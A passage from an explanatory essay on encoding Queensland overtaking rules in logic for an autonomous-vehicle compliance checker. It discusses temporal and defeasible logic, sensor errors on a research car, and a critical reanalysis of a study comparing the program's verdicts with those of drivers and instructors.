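gap ≥ v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)
```

With *v* at 25 metres per second, *u* at 20, both braking rates at 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of one second, the gap must be at least 39 metres. If a computer reacts in 0.3 seconds, 22 metres is enough. The law doesn't specify whose reaction time to use. A proof can guarantee that the checker applies the formula correctly, but someone still has to choose the numbers. The advantage over a query is that the choice is visible in the formal rule.

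Time raises a similar issue. The Queensland rules look at one step at a time, which is why the "until" in Rule 145 needs three separate bans. Temporal logic, with U for "until", can keep the rule in one piece:

```
¬SpeedUp  U  (HasPassed ∧ HasReturned ∧ FarEnoughAhead)
```

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, prefer metric temporal logic, which adds time limits such as "within three seconds". A snapshot rule could handle a duty to signal for three seconds only if a query checked the previous 60 steps and returned the result as an atom, which would move another piece of the law out of the rules and into the queries. Metric temporal logic still needs queries, because no sensor detects overtaking directly. Manas and Paschke also have to derive it from the vehicles' positions, directions and speeds over time.

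Temporal logic handles exceptions less neatly than defeasible logic. To let a driver cross the stop line at a red light to make way for an ambulance, Manas and Paschke rewrite the original formula to include the alternative. In defeasible logic, a coder would add one rule and one ranking. Chan, Li and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic* and illustrate the result with the United Kingdom's Highway Code. Their time intervals can have a start but no known end. This suits a vehicle that is still overtaking, whereas the Queensland program works on recordings of completed manoeuvres. Their logic also allows the person responsible for an act to differ from whoever carries it out, which is useful when software does the driving.

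The Queensland group's problem was still open in October 2025, when Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed the field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. Most projects covered only part of a traffic code, and researchers were taking thresholds from court decisions or from records of how people drive. One team used a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Another measured hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car must drift before it interferes with a neighbouring car. These thresholds are easier to defend in court than ones an engineer picks, although common driving habits are not always lawful.

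Some of the logics in the survey also measure *how far* a vehicle is from breaking a rule. At step 118, such a measure might show that the gap was 20 centimetres too short for one step. A developer would then know whether to look for a dangerous manoeuvre or a rounding error.

Manas and colleagues also describe systems that use a language model to interpret traffic law and generate advice for the vehicle. This avoids encoding every rule by hand, but the model may produce a rule that does not exist or misinterpret an exception. They present restricted English as a safer alternative. It is similar to Logical English but is converted into temporal logic.

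### From the simulator to a real car

The simulator provides the exact position of every vehicle, but a car on the road has to estimate positions, and under the one-step rule a single mistake can fail the whole manoeuvre. Suppose that perception errors produce a false prohibition at one step in a thousand, independently of one another. The chance that a lawful 222-step manoeuvre passes is then 0.999 to the power of 222, or about 80%, so the program would wrongly fail about one in five such manoeuvres. Real errors tend to come in runs, which would lower the failure rate, but a checker for road use would probably still need some way to discount brief errors.

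Some of the errors would affect these rules. Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study*, tested the sensors of a research car, ZOE2, on Queensland roads. Laser sensors sometimes left a trailer out of the outline of a road train, a truck combination that can be over 50 metres long. A checker using that outline could record the overtaking as finished while the car was still beside the last trailer. When the car was behind a road train, radar overestimated the distance to it, which would make an unsafe gap look safe. On uphill roads, the lasers picked up reflectors as obstacles, and the system often classified them as cyclists. A checker might then apply the passing distance for bicycles to a reflector.

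The program doesn't run in real time either. In the September 2023 article, Bhuiyan and colleagues say they did not consider computing performance and that running time varies with the number of rules and measurements. To keep up with the simulator's records, a live version would have to finish its queries and reasoning within 0.05 seconds. The queries are more likely to be the bottleneck than the reasoning, because the time needed to draw conclusions in basic defeasible logic grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

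In the same article, the group announces a plan to try the method on CARRS-Q's level 4 vehicle, which can drive itself within a predefined area. There appears to be no published report of the test. The vehicle was probably ZOE2, a converted electric Renault that Queensland University of Technology manages jointly with the state government. iMOVE Australia's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety Study* lists the car's trials from August 2019 to February 2023, and iMOVE Australia's *Safely deploying automated vehicles on Australian roads* summarises the results. Neither mentions a rule checker, but the listed trials all took place before the group announced its plan.

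ZOE2 would have been an awkward choice for testing automated overtaking. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Pilot* page gives its top speed in automated mode as 50 km/h and mentions overtaking only as a feature that its French builder might add later. That top speed had already forced a change of plan in the road-train study, so an expert driver steered by hand while the software displayed its planned actions.

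The group could still test the checker on real data without a car that overtakes by itself. ZOE2 can record its sensor data while a person drives, and it began collecting some 11,000 kilometres of driving data in 2021. If those recordings include overtaking, the group could convert them to the ontologies' format and run the program on them afterwards, as they do with the simulator's records. The environment ontology would also need an accurate map, because queries such as the centre-of-road test depend on the number of lanes. Rakotonirainy and colleagues also found that accurate high-definition maps were critical for overtaking when they tried rule-based decisions around road trains.

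## Comparing the system's verdicts with those of drivers

To test the program's verdicts, the group asked 32 people with Australian driving licences to judge the same simulated manoeuvres and counted how often they agreed with the program. Bhuiyan and colleagues write in their September 2023 article that none of the earlier projects they reviewed had compared its results with human judgement.

### How the study worked

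The researchers designed eight overtaking scenarios in the simulator and made five versions of each, 40 manoeuvres in all. Two of the five versions were clear cases and three were borderline, as measured against the program's own thresholds. If the program required a safe distance of 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres was a clear case and a gap of 9 or 11 metres was borderline.

Twenty-four participants were ordinary drivers, whose experience ranged from under five years to more than ten. The other eight were driving instructors, whom the researchers approached through their driving schools and treated as experts. Each driver judged 10 videos for a $25 gift card. Each instructor judged 20 for $150, with a ten-minute break halfway. This produced 400 judgements, ten for each manoeuvre (six from drivers and four from instructors).

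Participants worked alone. They watched each manoeuvre twice, with three views on the screen at once, and decided from their own knowledge of the Queensland rules whether it was legal. If they thought it was illegal, they wrote down why.

Bhuiyan and colleagues expected that people could come close to 100% "accuracy" on the clear cases and would be near 50% on the borderline ones. The September 2022 paper by Bhuiyan and colleagues has both the percentages and the counts of disagreements, so a reader can check one against the other:

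| Agreement with the program | Clear | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, as published | 84.85% | 59.38% |
| Legality, recalculated from the counts | 83.1% | 60.4% |
| Reason, as published | 86.35% | 59.26% |
| Reason, recalculated from the counts | 85.1% | 60.7% |

Participants disagreed with the program about legality in 27 of 160 clear judgements and 95 of 240 borderline ones. They disagreed about the reason in 10 of 67 clear judgements and 35 of 89 borderline ones. The rates calculated from these counts differ from the published rates by less than two percentage points, too little to affect any argument below. They may differ because the researchers averaged the drivers' and instructors' rates instead of pooling all the judgements.

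### What the clear cases can show

The 83% agreement on clear cases is the best evidence for the program, since a participant who guessed would have agreed with the system's verdict about half the time. But participants still rejected about one in six verdicts on manoeuvres that the researchers designed to be easy.

The clear cases also test the thresholds only roughly. In the 10-metre example, the program classifies a 1-metre gap as illegal and a 20-metre gap as legal. A program with a threshold of 3 metres, or of 18, would give the same two verdicts. High agreement on such cases suggests that the threshold isn't wildly wrong, but not that 10 metres is correct.

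The researchers could run a more precise test by showing people the same manoeuvre with gaps of 4, 6, 8 metres and so on, and finding the gap at which half of them call it legal. They could then compare that gap with the program's threshold.

### Why the borderline figure can't support the program

Bhuiyan and colleagues describe the borderline result as a 50% outcome and take it as a sign that the borderline cases "are really borderline". They then cite the clear and borderline rates together as grounds for calling the system promising. The borderline rate can't support both conclusions, because if people split evenly over a manoeuvre, half of them will agree with any answer the program gives, even a random one.

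People may not have split evenly on the borderline manoeuvres, either. An average of 60% could mean that participants divided six to four on every one. It could also mean that all ten agreed with the program on 14 manoeuvres, split evenly on one and disagreed with it on the other nine. In the second case, hardly any of the manoeuvres would have been borderline to the people watching, and the program would have contradicted a unanimous view nine times. The two papers give only totals across manoeuvres, which are consistent with both possibilities. The ten answers for each manoeuvre would show how people split.

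### Were people more lenient than the program?

The program classified 25 of the 40 manoeuvres as illegal. The September 2022 paper seems to mean that each scenario had one clearly legal and one clearly illegal version. If so, and if the program classified those 16 manoeuvres as the researchers intended, 8 of the 25 illegal manoeuvres were clear cases and the other 17 were among the 24 borderline ones. On these assumptions, a participant who answered "illegal" to every borderline video without watching it would have agreed with the program 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the actual participants.

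A second assumption makes it possible to estimate which way people disagreed. Ten judgements on each of 25 illegal manoeuvres make 250, but Bhuiyan and colleagues count only 156 judgements about reasons. Participants gave a reason only when they thought a manoeuvre was illegal. The 156 are therefore probably the cases in which the participant and the program both answered "illegal". The rest follows by subtraction:

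| Program's verdict | Participants answered "illegal" | Participants answered "legal" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, illegal | 67 | 13 |
| Clear, legal | 14 | 66 |
| Borderline, illegal | 89 | 81 |
| Borderline, legal | 14 | 56 |

If this reconstruction is right, participants were more lenient than the program. They answered "illegal" 46% of the time, while the program classified 62.5% of the manoeuvres as illegal. In 94 of the 122 disagreements, the program classified the manoeuvre as illegal and the participant thought it was legal. On the borderline cases, a program that always answered "legal" would have matched participants 57% of the time, barely less than the real program's 60%.

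Still, participants answered "illegal" more often for borderline manoeuvres that the program classified as illegal (52% of judgements) than for those it classified as legal (20%). Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance given how often each gives either answer. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Calculated from the reconstructed counts, kappa is about 0.66 for the clear cases and 0.25 for the borderline ones. The borderline result is weak evidence in the program's favour, and it is uncertain because the 400 judgements came from only 32 people and are not independent of one another.

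The September 2022 paper lists the judgements about reasons separately for drivers and instructors, so the same assumptions allow a partial comparison of the two groups. Instructors agreed with the program's "illegal" verdict in 41 of 68 borderline judgements (60%), and drivers in 48 of 102 (47%). Both groups agreed with the program in about five-sixths of their judgements on the clearly illegal manoeuvres. The instructors may have applied the rules more strictly in close cases, but there were only eight of them, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't separate the two groups' disagreements about manoeuvres that the program classified as legal.

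The agreement on reasons also looks less impressive on this reading, because it leaves out everyone who thought the manoeuvre was legal. Participants matched the program on both verdict and reason in 57 of the 80 judgements on clearly illegal manoeuvres (71%), and in 54 of the 170 on borderline illegal ones (32%). A developer who wants to know what a vehicle did wrong needs the reason as well as the verdict. Participants gave their reasons in their own words, so someone had to decide whether each one matched the program's, and neither paper gives criteria for this.

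### Who was mistaken when they disagreed?

In the September 2022 paper, Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to participants' poor knowledge of the road rules. They write that some participants overlooked important factors and accepted unlawful manoeuvres, while others were too strict. For example, several participants, including instructors, called one manoeuvre illegal because it involved overtaking on the left, which the researchers describe as lawful in Queensland.

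The participants may well have been mistaken here, since it is easy to remember the ban in Rule 141 and forget its exceptions, but that depends on whether an exception applied to the manoeuvre. They were also stricter than the program in this example, which was the case in only 28 of the 122 disagreements, according to the reconstructed figures.

The more common kind of disagreement, in which people accepted what the program rejected, is harder to explain because participants who answered "legal" didn't have to write anything. In the September 2023 article, which is more cautious on this point, Bhuiyan and colleagues say that participants understood the rules differently and that they have no information about why people chose as they did.

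Blaming the participants for disagreements also undermines the test. The group recruited them to find out whether the program was right, but if every disagreement counts as a participant's error, no result could have counted against the program. The group's stated expectations have the same problem, since they use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the program.

The researchers say that the discrepancies could not have arisen if they had been able to select volunteers with a test on the road rules. But such a test needs an answer key, and if the key followed the group's reading of the rules, selection would raise agreement without making the program more correct. A key written by independent lawyers would avoid this.

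Participants may have disagreed with the program for reasons other than ignorance of the law. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see everything in a video, especially with three views to follow and a limit on replays. The program had exact positions from the simulator, whereas participants had to estimate distances by eye, and few people could reliably tell a 9-metre gap from an 11-metre one on a screen. Many borderline disagreements may therefore have been about what happened on the road rather than what the law requires. Printing the distances and speeds beside each video would have separated these two kinds of disagreement.

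The program fails a whole manoeuvre for one prohibited step, which could also explain why people seemed more lenient. A step lasts only one or two frames of ordinary video, so a viewer would probably miss it or think it too trivial to matter. The researchers could check this by counting the prohibited steps in each manoeuvre that the program classed as illegal. If people agreed with the program more often as the count rose, failing manoeuvres for a single step would be a likely source of the disagreement.

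The program may also be wrong. If a query misses an exception to a ban, as the centre-of-road test does on two-lane roads, the program will be stricter than the law, and a well-informed driver will seem too lenient. The published totals do not show whether any of the 40 manoeuvres involved such an error.

### Only a court can settle what the rules mean

Bhuiyan and co-authors acknowledge in their December 2022 paper in Borges and colleagues that they have no authoritative standard to test against, because under Australia's constitution only the judiciary can give the "gold standard" interpretation of the rules. They say they therefore cannot reach a final view on how far their encoding coincides with the legislation, and that this limits any attempt to formalise law.

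They are right that neither drivers nor programmers can settle what "clear view" means. But courts decide particular cases on their facts, so a ruling that one driver's view was not clear may not give a distance that a coder could use for the next driver. The researchers could still use past decisions as test cases, by reconstructing the facts of an overtaking case in the simulator and checking whether the program reaches the same result as the court.

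Even without a final authority, some opinions are more useful than others. Driving instructors know how to teach safe overtaking, but they don't specialise in working out how an exception in one rule interacts with a ban in another. The study had no panel of lawyers. Westhofen and co-workers say that a system should ideally classify a scenario as lawful exactly when a legal expert would. They acknowledge that lawyers can disagree, but set that difficulty aside by assuming an agreed legal interpretation.

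They also think that a perfect match is unattainable, so their priority is that the expert should accept any scenario the system accepts. A system that is too lax lets illegal driving through, which is worse than the nuisance an overly strict one causes its developers. By this measure the Queensland program does better than its overall score suggests. According to the reconstructed figures, participants agreed with its "legal" verdicts in 122 of 150 judgements (81%), compared with 62% for its "illegal" verdicts. However, the participants were drivers and instructors rather than legal experts, and a lawyer might have objected to manoeuvres that they accepted.

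The agreement rates don't isolate how well the group translated the rules into logic, although the group treats them as a measure of this in the December 2022 paper. Each verdict also depends on the queries, the thresholds and the way the program combines time steps, and a fault in any of these could lower agreement. A faulty rule could also go unnoticed if it applied to none of the manoeuvres. For example, the overtaking vehicle was a simulated autonomous car, so participants' answers could not have exposed the ranking that seems to be missing for motorcyclists who are edge filtering.
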